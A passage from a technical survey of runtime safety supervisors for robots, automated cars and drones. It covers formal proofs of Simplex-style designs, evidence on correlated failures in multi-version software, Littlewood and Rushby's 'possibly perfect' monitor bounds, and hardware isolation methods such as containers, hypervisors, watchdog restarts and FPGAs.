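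The two sets of results are also hard to compare because the trials used different settings, so a difference between them could come from the room or the robot. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a project proposal for the same laboratory, would address this with a simulated copy of the room, so that a virtual and a physical Scout Mini could perform the same task. *Corroborative verification* means comparing the results of formal models, simulation and physical tests, so that a disagreement reveals an error in one of them.

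### Two subsystems on one computer

In the Safe-ROS design, the supervisor should be independent of the primary controller, built differently from it and physically separate, ideally with its own processor and additional sensors. In the prototype, however, the two shared hardware, a LiDAR and some ROS software. Benjumea and colleagues explain that they had limited resources and wanted only a proof of concept.

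The agent is still partly separate from the navigation software. It runs outside ROS in a Java environment, while the navigation software uses Python and C++, so a programming error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But a failed LiDAR would give both bad data, and nobody had verified the shared operating system to a safety standard. The team believes the two subsystems could run on separate machines but has not yet tried it.

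They also acknowledge that stopping may leave the robot next to a hazard, and that they have not shown how the safety of the whole system follows from the behaviour of its two halves. They plan to inject faults and to run enough trials for statistical analysis. Nuclear regulators or site operators would have to accept the verification tools before anyone could deploy the robot.

### A proof that includes the time between checks

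A different formal method can keep the timing that Safe-ROS lost. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe a supervised machine as a program that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion:

$$\big((?M;\ m_{\tau,M}(\alpha))\ \cup\ (?\neg M;\ \beta)\big)^{*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the machine under its primary controller, $\beta$ is the machine under its fallback controller, and $M$ is the condition the monitor checks. The term $m_{\tau,M}(\alpha)$ means that the primary controller never runs for longer than $\tau$ without a new check of $M$. A question mark denotes a test, $\cup$ denotes a choice, and the star denotes repetition. If $M$ holds, the primary controller runs until a check fails; otherwise, the fallback runs.

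To prove that a safety property $S$ always holds, an engineer chooses a handover condition $G$ that only recoverable states satisfy. Three facts then need proof:

1. At the start, $S$ is true, and so is $M$ or $G$.
2. If the primary controller starts from a safe state and runs under monitoring, $S$ is still true afterwards, and so is $M$ or $G$.
3. If the fallback starts where $G$ is true, $S$ remains true for as long as it runs.

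Slagel and colleagues proved in PVS, an interactive theorem prover, that these three facts together guarantee $S$ for the whole system. For each new machine, engineers therefore only have to prove the three facts for their own controller, fallback and monitor.

In the team's example, a vehicle must stop a set distance from a wall. The primary controller may accelerate in any way up to a fixed limit, and the proof assumes nothing else about it. The fallback brakes at a rate equal to that limit. As in their work on drones, the team discovered during the proof that the time between checks needs an upper limit. The position where the fallback takes over allows for the distance the vehicle can cover in that time.

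Slagel and colleagues therefore prove that the vehicle itself stays clear of the wall, whereas Safe-ROS proves only that the agent comes to hold a belief. But their vehicle is only a model, in which the monitor reads the exact position and speed and the brakes respond at once. They explicitly leave aside the difficulties of industrial deployment. To use the proof on the Scout Mini, an engineer would have to add sensor error and actuator delay to the model and then show that the robot's software matches it.

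### A supervisor that stops a car at the roadside

In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) implemented a model-checked design on a real car, an electric research vehicle at KTH in Stockholm that drives itself between two parking lots. Their supervisor has a wider role than the one in Safe-ROS because it also controls when the ordinary path planners run, in addition to responding to failures. The car therefore cannot complete a journey without it.

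If the GPS fails or a planner finds no path, the supervisor activates a separate safe-stop planner. This planner has a library of stopping manoeuvres that engineers computed in advance. It selects those that suit the current speed, discards any that would cause a collision, and picks the best of the rest according to where and how soon the car would stop. If the safe-stop planner finds no usable manoeuvre, the supervisor orders emergency braking, which will probably leave the car in a traffic lane.

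The team designed the supervisor as a state machine, a diagram of operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. A tool converted the diagram into C++ for the car. The team also translated the diagram by hand into the input language of SPIN, a model checker, added models of the other components, and checked seven requirements. One is that the car must not drive past the end of a path unless the next path is known. Another is that a sensor failure must always lead to a safe stop or an emergency stop.

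SPIN confirmed all seven requirements in 247 seconds. The hardest, that every mission ends in one of the permitted final states, took 136 seconds and about 127 million search steps. Krook and colleagues also used SPIN to check a statement they wanted to be false, that the car never reaches its goal, and it found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds. Without that result, some of the requirements might have held merely because the modelled car could never finish a journey. A similar test would settle the doubt about Safe-ROS. The engineers could use the model checker to test the claim that "too close" never occurs, and the check should fail.

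The team simulated a GPS failure during a drive, first in software and then on the real vehicle, to look for differences between the model and the car. The car stopped at the side of the road both times. The team reports no design errors found with SPIN, so the study does not show whether model checking found anything that ordinary testing would have missed.

The proof depends on assumptions about the other components, for example that the emergency brake can always stop the car. The requirement that the car eventually stops has no deadline, as in Safe-ROS. Krook and colleagues also did not resolve how to detect many of the hazards that should trigger a safe stop, or how to stop safely when an actuator has failed. An error in the hand translation could also make SPIN verify a design that differs from the one in the car.

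### Measuring the supervisor's own delay

A deadline is useful only if the supervisor's computer can meet it every time. Moller, Neher and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured this part of the delay in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their supervisor checks the trajectories a car's motion planner proposes. The planner is meant to run on a powerful general-purpose computer, while the supervisor runs on a separate 800-megahertz processor with a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks within predictable times.

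For each trajectory, the supervisor checks whether acceleration, curvature, rate of change of curvature and turning rate are within the car's physical limits. It also calculates how far the trajectory departs from a reference path and a desired speed. If no new trajectory arrives within a set time, the supervisor issues a negative verdict, because a planner that has stopped responding is dangerous even if its last trajectory was sound. In Safe-ROS, by contrast, nothing reacts when messages stop.

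The team ran the same supervisor on the real-time processor and on a fast desktop computer:

| | Real-time processor | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average run time | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest run time | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Largest deviation from the average | 0.10 ms | 1.36 ms |

The desktop was more than six times faster on average but had the longer worst case. A supervisor's switching distance has to allow for the worst case, so the slower real-time processor is the better choice here. Its times were similarly consistent in three further runs of 10,000 trajectories each, with a few outliers. These measurements don't prove an upper limit, but they are far below the 100 milliseconds that Moller and colleagues cite as the maximum response time for an autonomous vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 2.4 centimetres in 1.2 milliseconds and 2 metres in 100 milliseconds.

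Communication times were less predictable, as messages to the supervisor and its answers sometimes took longer to arrive when message traffic was heavy. The run times in the table do not include this delay, but any calculation of stopping distance would have to include it.

The prototype is also far from complete. Moller and colleagues tested it on prerecorded trajectories, not on output from a running planner. It does not yet check for obstacles, so it would accept a smooth trajectory that led into a parked car. The planned obstacle check would use objects detected by the main driving software, so the supervisor would also miss any object that software missed. When the team inserted gaps between messages, the supervisor detected them and logged warnings, but there was no fallback controller to respond. The team plans to add one that can generate an emergency manoeuvre from limited information,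 and to test the whole system in simulation before installing it in a vehicle.

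## Why can a separate supervisor be assured on its own?

The Dafny proof for the Scout Mini covers every possible navigation command, so it would still hold if somebody replaced the navigation software. In general, engineers can assure a supervisor without examining the primary controller if four premises hold:

1. Every command reaches the actuators through the decision module. Engineers have to trace the wiring and message channels and look for any other program that can command the motors.
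2. The supervisor uses nothing that the primary controller produces, apart from the command it is checking. Engineers have to trace each input to its source. They also need evidence that the primary controller cannot delay the supervisor or overwrite its memory, which is easier to obtain if the two run on separate hardware.
3. The supervisor follows its rule, on time. Proofs, model checking and timing measurements provide this evidence.
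4. The rule is sufficient for safety in the stated operating conditions. This requires tests of braking distances, sensor errors and delays on the real machine, because a proof takes these values as given.

None of these premises concerns how the primary controller chooses its commands. Developers can therefore retrain or replace the controller and keep the evidence for the supervisor, as long as the change doesn't open a new path to the actuators or take the machine into new operating conditions. A new planner might, for example, shorten a trip by sending the robot down a ramp, where it needs more room to brake than on the level floor where engineers tested it.

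Designers can break the second premise while trying to prevent false interventions. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the fuel pumps had two control computers, and the one rated healthier was in charge. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had data from more sensors than the separate unit. The mistaken health rating therefore also disabled the check on the fuel computers.

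### Why multiplying failure probabilities goes wrong

Engineers can rarely be certain of all four premises, so they also need to estimate how often the primary controller and the supervisor will fail together. Suppose the primary controller mishandles one dangerous situation in a thousand and the supervisor misses one in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one dangerous situation in a million.

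Engineers accept this calculation for parts that wear out physically. A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, cautions that its conclusion does not apply directly to software. A design fault has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and the same input may also trigger a fault in another program.

The best-known test of independence dates from 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs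 on a million simulated cases, which they equated with about twenty years of operation, and compared the results with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

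Some of the students made the same mistake in a task that required deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the second possibility. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher cannot explain them.

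Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of combining separately written programs, and three of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no common development method and had tested too little, and that the programs were small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of coincident failures, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the team had tested for independence.

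The most persuasive part of Knight and Leveson's reply concerns the NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, because one of the critics took part in it. According to Knight and Leveson, the developers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the failures still were not independent. Knight was also a co-author of the study, so it was not an independent check on his own work.

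Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not claim that separate versions are useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell substantially, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot confirm independence at the failure rates required of the most critical systems. Joint failures at those rates would be too rare to observe in any practical test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are nevertheless experimenting again with many versions written from one specification, because language models have made programs cheap to write. Lower cost does not prevent shared mistakes,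 and versions from one model may share more of them than versions from 27 students.

### Some situations are hard for both

Littlewood and Miller explained in 1989 why separately developed programs fail together. They start from a *demand*, an occasion on which a safety system has to act. For each demand $x$, the difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ is the probability that a program developed in the same way as channel A would fail on it, and $\theta_B(x)$ is the same for channel B. The two programs fail independently on any one demand, so the probability that both fail on $x$ is $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$. The average over all demands is

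$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the channels' overall failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard and that each channel fails on 10 per cent of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on 0.1 per cent of all demands, and multiplying these two rates gives a joint failure probability of $10^{-6}$. The true figure is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the covariance.

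For a supervised car, a child running out from between parked vehicles could be one of the hard demands, because it leaves both the primary controller and the supervisor very little time to react. The supervisor still helps in this example, since the primary controller alone would fail ten times as often as the pair. If the two channels had trouble with entirely different demands, the covariance would be negative and they would never fail together. But engineers usually do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it, so they cannot calculate the probability that both channels fail together, even if they know each channel's failure rate exactly.

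### A supervisor that may contain no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering how likely the simpler channel is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails.

The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has two parts that can each shut the reactor down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never suffer a critical failure however long it operates.

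Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand and $q_B$ the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, because a perfect channel never fails. Therefore

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A\,q_B$$

The probabilities $p_A$ and $q_B$ can be multiplied because imperfection does not vary from one demand to the next. The simple channel either contained a fault before the demand arose or did not. If $p_A$ and $q_B$ are known, A's failure on a particular demand does not change the probability that the simple channel contains a fault.

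The inequality already allows for demands that are hard for both channels, because it uses the worst case, in which an imperfect channel B fails every time A does. If the primary controller (A) fails on one demand in a thousand and the supervisor (B) has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the joint failure probability is at most $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$.

This figure is an average over the supervisors that developers might have produced, and it may not be the failure rate of any actual machine. There is a 99 per cent chance that the supervisor contains no relevant fault, which makes the joint failure rate zero, and a 1 per cent chance that it contains one, in which case the rate could be as high as $10^{-3}$. If the supervisor does contain a fault, every machine in a fleet with identical software would have the same one.

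Assessors need different evidence for the two numbers. Littlewood and Rushby think random tests under realistic conditions can support values of $p_A$ down to about $10^{-4}$. Evidence for $q_B$ comes from proofs, other analysis and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $q_B$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing this probability, and they chose the cautious $10^{-2}$ for their own example. If assessors find even one critical fault, they can no longer claim that the channel is perfect, and the developers have to replace it.

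When developers retrain the primary controller, $q_B$ stays the same but $p_A$ may change, so they have to measure it again. Until they do, to be safe they must assume that the new controller might fail on every demand, which raises the bound from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$.

### False interventions

A reactor protection system waits for demands, whereas a robot's primary controller acts all the time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the analysis to a monitor that watches a continuously operating channel, and they calculate rates:

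$$r_{\text{missed}} \le m_1 + f_A\,q_1 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{false}} \le m_2 + f_B\,q_2$$

Here $f_A$ is the rate at which the primary controller violates a safety requirement, and $q_1$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation. Similarly, $q_2$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, and $f_B$ is the false-alarm rate if it does. The terms $m_1$ and $m_2$ cover failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor.

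If the primary controller violates a requirement once in a thousand hours and $q_1$ is $10^{-3}$, missed interventions that aren't caused by shared parts occur at most once in a million hours. A false intervention can happen without any mistake by the primary controller, so protection against it depends entirely on the monitor's quality. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a false alarm has serious consequences, assessors need a very strong claim, such as a $q_2$ of $10^{-6}$. Alternatively, failure-free tests might show that $f_B$ is no more than about $10^{-3}$, in which case a $q_2$ of $10^{-3}$ would be enough.

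To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the harm that kind of failure causes and add the results. In the A340, a false alarm would have done little harm, because the pilots would have worked through a standard checklist. They assume that some other part of the system responds to the alarm. In a supervisor, the fallback controller responds, so any claim of perfection has to cover the fallback too.

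A false intervention was much more dangerous on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so they had programmed it to treat them as a sign of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The roll rates were real, but the monitor had worked as specified.

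### Perfect with respect to what?

Flight 903 shows that a monitor can implement its rule without error and still intervene at the wrong moment. The Scout Mini's rule could trigger a stop too late even if it were programmed without error, because a fast robot that starts braking 5 centimetres from an obstacle would still hit it.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish perfection from proof. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong, so assessors must include that doubt in their estimates. A monitored quantity such as roll rate is also only an indicator of the event that matters, and its reliability may vary with the situation. Its accuracy can have a failure rate, but it cannot be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. A very small $q_1$ or $q_2$ is of little use if the monitor checks the wrong thing.

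They recommend choosing what to monitor from the system's *assurance case*, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The requirements of individual components are a poorer source, because critical software usually meets them even when the system is in danger. In the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks would probably have raised the alarm much earlier than a low-fuel-level warning, with few false alarms.

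Engineers have a weaker case for claiming that a learned monitor is perfect. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes monitors that receive the same inputs as the learned component they watch and predict how risky its output is. Bondavalli (2024), in slides for a meeting on dependable computing, lists errors that remain in learned components after training and warns that their confidence scores do not necessarily show how likely they are to be correct. Engineers can measure how often such a monitor fails, but they can rarely argue that it never will. They therefore need the covariance again, and it may well be large because an unusual input can mislead both the monitor and the component it watches.

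### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The bound $p_A\,q_B$ assumes that both numbers are known, but assessors can only estimate them, and one estimate may affect the other. If the primary controller fails in tests, an assessor may suspect that the task is harder than expected and become less confident in the supervisor too.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks the task is equally likely to be easy or difficult. If it is easy, $p_A$ is 0.0002 and $q_B$ is 0.002. If it is difficult, they are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, but the average of the products is $1.64 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. The difference is again a covariance, now between the assessor's beliefs about $p_A$ and $q_B$.

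Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a problem common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They give this problem its own probability, $C$, and assume that both channels fail if it is present. The bound is then approximately $C + p_A\,q_B$. They suggest a $C$ of $10^{-5}$, taken from a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failures. This doubles the total in their example to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Even if $p_A$ and $q_B$ were both $10^{-4}$, making their product $10^{-8}$, the total could not fall below $10^{-5}$.

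Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a bound that does not require the assessor to say how the two beliefs are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the doubts about them. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent confident that $q_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85 per cent confident that the joint probability is below $10^{-8}$. This leaves a doubt of up to 15 per cent, and the bound does not limit how unreliable the system might be if the joint claim is false.

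Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider an assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of two claims, that the complex channel fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 and that the simple one has less than a 1 per cent chance of being inadequate. These claims alone limit the average probability of joint failure only to about 0.05, because the two 5 per cent doubts might coincide, and both channels might then always fail. If the assessor is also certain that the two probabilities do not exceed $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$, this limit falls to about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Assessors therefore need evidence about the worst plausible values of these probabilities as well as the likely ones.

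The same work deals with another difficulty. A long series of tests without failure may mean that a program is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite series would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only for *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny value $\varepsilon$. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ gives about a 99 per cent chance that the channel never fails. If $q_B$ now stands for the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

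$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \varepsilon\,(1-q_B) + p_A\,q_B$$

With $p_A = 10^{-3}$, $q_B = 10^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, this is about $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, so the weaker claim costs almost nothing.

Successful tests can support quasi-perfection, but slowly. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-6}$ and starting values loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, six of which never failed. The upper limit on $q_B$ was 78 per cent after one successful test and still 74 per cent after 100,000. It became small only when they assumed ten million successful tests. With much stronger initial confidence in perfection, 100,000 tests lowered the limit from 10 to 2.5 per cent. Tests are therefore most useful for a supervisor that is already simple and well analysed.

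### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

For many supervisors, engineers cannot claim that every hazard is handled. They may instead measure *coverage*, the proportion of impending accidents that the supervisor prevents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage measured once can validly be reused after each retraining.

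The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. The safety monitor was a conventional program that used LiDAR to track objects ahead and braked if the car came too close. It stayed the same throughout and did not share the network's sensors. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which differed in route, traffic and random events. The researchers recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause one.

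The second and fifth versions show what happened:

| | Normal traffic, version 2 | Normal traffic, version 5 | Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | Twice as many vehicles, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the better-trained network crashed 26 per cent less often without the monitor but 18 per cent more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who reused version 2's coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 across all traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

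The monitor still made every version safer, and the supervised car crashed less often with the fifth version than with the first. Terrosi and colleagues stress that even their best network was unrealistically dangerous and that their results do not show how common this effect is in real vehicles. But the results do show that the effect can happen, so a safety argument cannot assume that coverage stays constant. They conclude that engineers who rely on measured coverage have to test the controller and monitor together every time the controller changes.

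This monitor's rule was not sufficient for safety, so the fourth premise was false and the experiment does not contradict the argument from the four premises. A supervisor that keeps the machine recoverable whatever the primary controller commands needs no coverage figure, but its guarantee applies only to the hazards in its model. If the model includes fixed obstacles but not pedestrians, a robot could be retrained to stop driving at pillars but have more accidents because it now travels closer to people. The proof about pillars would still be correct.

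## What does separate hardware add to separate software?

Engineers can assure a supervisor on its own only if the primary controller cannot delay it or overwrite its memory. The general property, that a fault in one component cannot make another fail, is called *freedom from interference*. Software alone can provide part of it. An operating system gives each process its own memory, so a crash in one does not stop another. But the processes still depend on the same operating system, processor and power supply.

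The table compares five ways to separate a supervisor from the primary controller and lists which faults on the primary controller's side the supervisor can survive with each. The supervisor survives a fault if it keeps running correctly and can still command the actuators. A program in a container runs with restrictions but shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with all other programs. In a hypervisor partition, the supervisor has its own operating system. The last row includes the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the configurable chip that Sha proposed for the simple, verified part.

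| Supervisor's location | Application crash | Operating-system failure | Memory corruption | Exhausted computing time | Processor fault | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Yes | No | Unless the operating system causes it | With limits on processor time and memory traffic | No | No |
| Outside the primary controller's container | Yes | No | Unless the operating system causes it | With the same limits | No | No |
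| Hypervisor partition | Yes | Yes | Unless the hypervisor causes it | With the same limits | No | No |
| Dedicated core on the same chip, with its own software | Yes | Yes | If the chip protects its memory | With limits on memory traffic | Only if the fault stays in another core | No |
| Separate processor or FPGA | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own memory | Yes, if it limits incoming messages | Yes | With its own supply |

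Designers can combine these methods by, for example, giving each hypervisor partition its own cores, as on the Pisa rover. A container survives the same faults as an ordinary process but makes it easier to restrict a program's access to devices, the network and computing time.

### Sharing an operating system

A supervisor may not get enough computing time even if it has a processor core to itself. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small four-rotor drone. The drone's computer, a four-core Raspberry Pi, runs the primary controller in a container limited to one core. The monitor and the fallback controller run outside the container. The primary controller cannot access the sensors or motors directly. It receives sensor readings over an internal network and returns motor commands 400 times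 a second.

In one flight, the team started a program in the container that continuously read or wrote a large array. Nothing else was running in the container, so the trusted controller outside it was flying the drone. The drone began to drift and soon crashed. The program had overloaded the memory that all four cores share, even though it took no time on the trusted controller's cores. When the team repeated the attack with MemGuard, a Linux extension that limits how often each core can access memory, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied.

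The monitor handled two other attacks. When a program flooded the channel for motor commands, the drone flew in widening circles until its tilt exceeded a limit. The monitor then stopped accepting commands from the container and switched to the fallback. It also switched when the team shut down the primary controller in flight and the commands stopped arriving.

These tests covered only attacks that exhaust a shared resource. Chen and colleagues excluded software bugs and hardware failures. They assumed that an attacker could not escape from the container and that the operating system was verified, but the prototype ran on ordinary Linux because they found no autopilot hardware that worked with a verified system.

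The processor cores were idle 95 to 99 per cent of the time both with and without the container, but only 77 to 86 per cent of the time with a virtual machine. The virtual machine result does not apply to a hypervisor that lets each partition use its cores directly, because this virtual machine imitated a different processor in software.

### Restarting the whole computer

If the drone's Linux kernel crashes, the fallback controller running on it stops too. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, propose restarting the computer after such a crash, before the machine becomes unsafe. With this method, the supervisor and the primary controller can share one processor and one operating system.

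In each control cycle, the fallback controller runs first and places its command in the actuator's buffer. The primary controller then calculates its own command, and the decision module replaces the fallback's command only if the new one is safe. If the primary controller or the decision module fails to finish, the fallback's safe command is already in the buffer.

A *watchdog timer* detects failures with a hardware countdown that resets the computer unless software stops it in time. A small program stops the countdown only if the fallback controller has finished on schedule. When the operating system crashes, that program stops running too, and the countdown runs out. The computer then reloads all its software from read-only memory and reruns the tasks the restart interrupted.

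Rerunning tasks after a restart can itself cause delays. In one example with three tasks, all met their deadlines without a restart, but a single restart made the slowest one late, even though the example assumed that the restart itself took no time. Abdi and colleagues therefore derive conditions under which the critical tasks will still finish on time, and compare several scheduling methods in a simulator. A real restart also takes time, which adds to the delay that the switching distance has to cover.

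The method assumes that a fault can stop the fallback controller's output but cannot change it. An operating system that overwrites the fallback's memory could break this assumption, because the fallback might then send a wrong command on time and the watchdog would not react. A restart also cannot repair a damaged processor.

### Two operating systems on one chip

A hypervisor lets the supervisor keep running without a restart when the primary controller's operating system fails. In the pendulum experiment, Nesti and colleagues gave Linux and the neural network three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and gave the supervisor one core, 256 megabytes and a small real-time operating system. Only the supervisor could access the sensors and the motor. It sent the pendulum's state to the network and checked that the command it got back was recent, so it could switch to the fallback if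 Linux crashed or responded too late.

The hypervisor can also reserve memory traffic for each partition, which addresses the weakness that brought down the container drone. It can also divide the cache, a small, fast memory that the cores share.

Timing was much tighter for the pendulum than for the rover. In 10,000 samples, a pendulum reading took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to reach the network and come back as a command, including the network's calculation. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest sample left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. The supervisor took at most 0.0004 milliseconds to calculate the index that triggers a switch. The rover had a 100-millisecond period, and more than 99 per cent of its test messages travelled between the partitions and back within 0.01 milliseconds.

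The rover was harder to build, however. Its supervisor ran a reduced version of Linux and the robot software ROS 2, which needed two of the four cores and contain far more code to verify than the pendulum's small operating system. The team had to assign each port to one partition, so they connected the LiDAR and motors to the supervisor's partition and the camera and internet to the network's. They needed several attempts to make the partitions exchange data reliably and quickly, and they have not yet measured how much extra power the setup uses.

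The experiments tested the supervisor more than the isolation. None of the disturbances, from the push on the pendulum to the doubled network output, involved crashing Linux or attacking the hypervisor. The claim that the supervisor would survive such events therefore rests on the hypervisor's design. Three of the seven authors disclose ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor. Even a perfect hypervisor would not protect the supervisor from a fault in the chip that both partitions share.

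### Moving the supervisor to an FPGA

Early Simplex designs ran the primary controller, the decision module and the fallback controller as programs on one computer. An error in the operating system, the communication software or the processor could therefore make even a verified fallback fail. To remove this dependence, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the decision module and the fallback controller to an FPGA and left the primary controller on an ordinary processor. They described this design, *System-Level Simplex*, in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*.

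Bak and colleagues also automated part of the design work with tools that construct and check a formal description of the architecture, then generate the code that configures the chip. The design withstood faults they injected into the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. For a cardiac pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of the device.

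Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), applies the method to an industrial case, which its keywords link to the farm-machinery maker John Deere. Bak used a model checker to develop and verify the decision logic, then generated the hardware code. The case shows that engineers can turn verified logic into a chip design. They would also need operating data to know how often the finished machine would fail.

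A later version of the architecture shows how commands reach the actuators. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, used it to balance a pendulum on a moving cart:

1. The FPGA reads the pendulum's angle and the cart's position, and copies them to a memory area that the main computer can read.
2. The primary controller, on the main computer, calculates a motor command and writes it to the same area.
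3. The fallback controller, on the FPGA, calculates its own command from the same readings.
4. The decision module chooses between the two commands, and the FPGA sends the chosen one to the motor.

The main computer has no other connection to the motor, so it cannot bypass the decision module. The standard version of this laboratory pendulum connects directly to a computer, so the team had to rewire it. They put a small microcontroller board between the pendulum and the FPGA, which made both controllers depend on that board as well.

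Mohan and colleagues designed this version to withstand attacks such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers, drove motors outside their normal speed range and hid the change from the operators. As long as nobody can reprogram the FPGA during operation, even an attacker with full control of the main computer cannot make the FPGA send a command that violates its safety limits.

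The FPGA also checks for signs of an attack before the pendulum starts to fall. The primary controller's program normally takes 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per cycle and signals the FPGA when it starts and finishes. If a run takes less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds, the fallback takes over. To imitate malicious code, the team added loops of different lengths to the program, and the FPGA detected even the shortest one. Without the timing check, the monitor needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect an attacker applying full voltage to the motor. A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.

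An attacker who reproduces the normal timing can avoid early detection. The safety limits are then the only protection, and they work only against dangers the designers anticipated. Stuxnet switched motors back and forth between very high and very low frequencies, and a supervisor without a rule against this would have allowed it. The timing check could also cause false interventions, because the program took much longer than usual when the connection between the computer and the FPGA was busy. Mohan and colleagues expect a proper real-time computer to keep such delays within known bounds.

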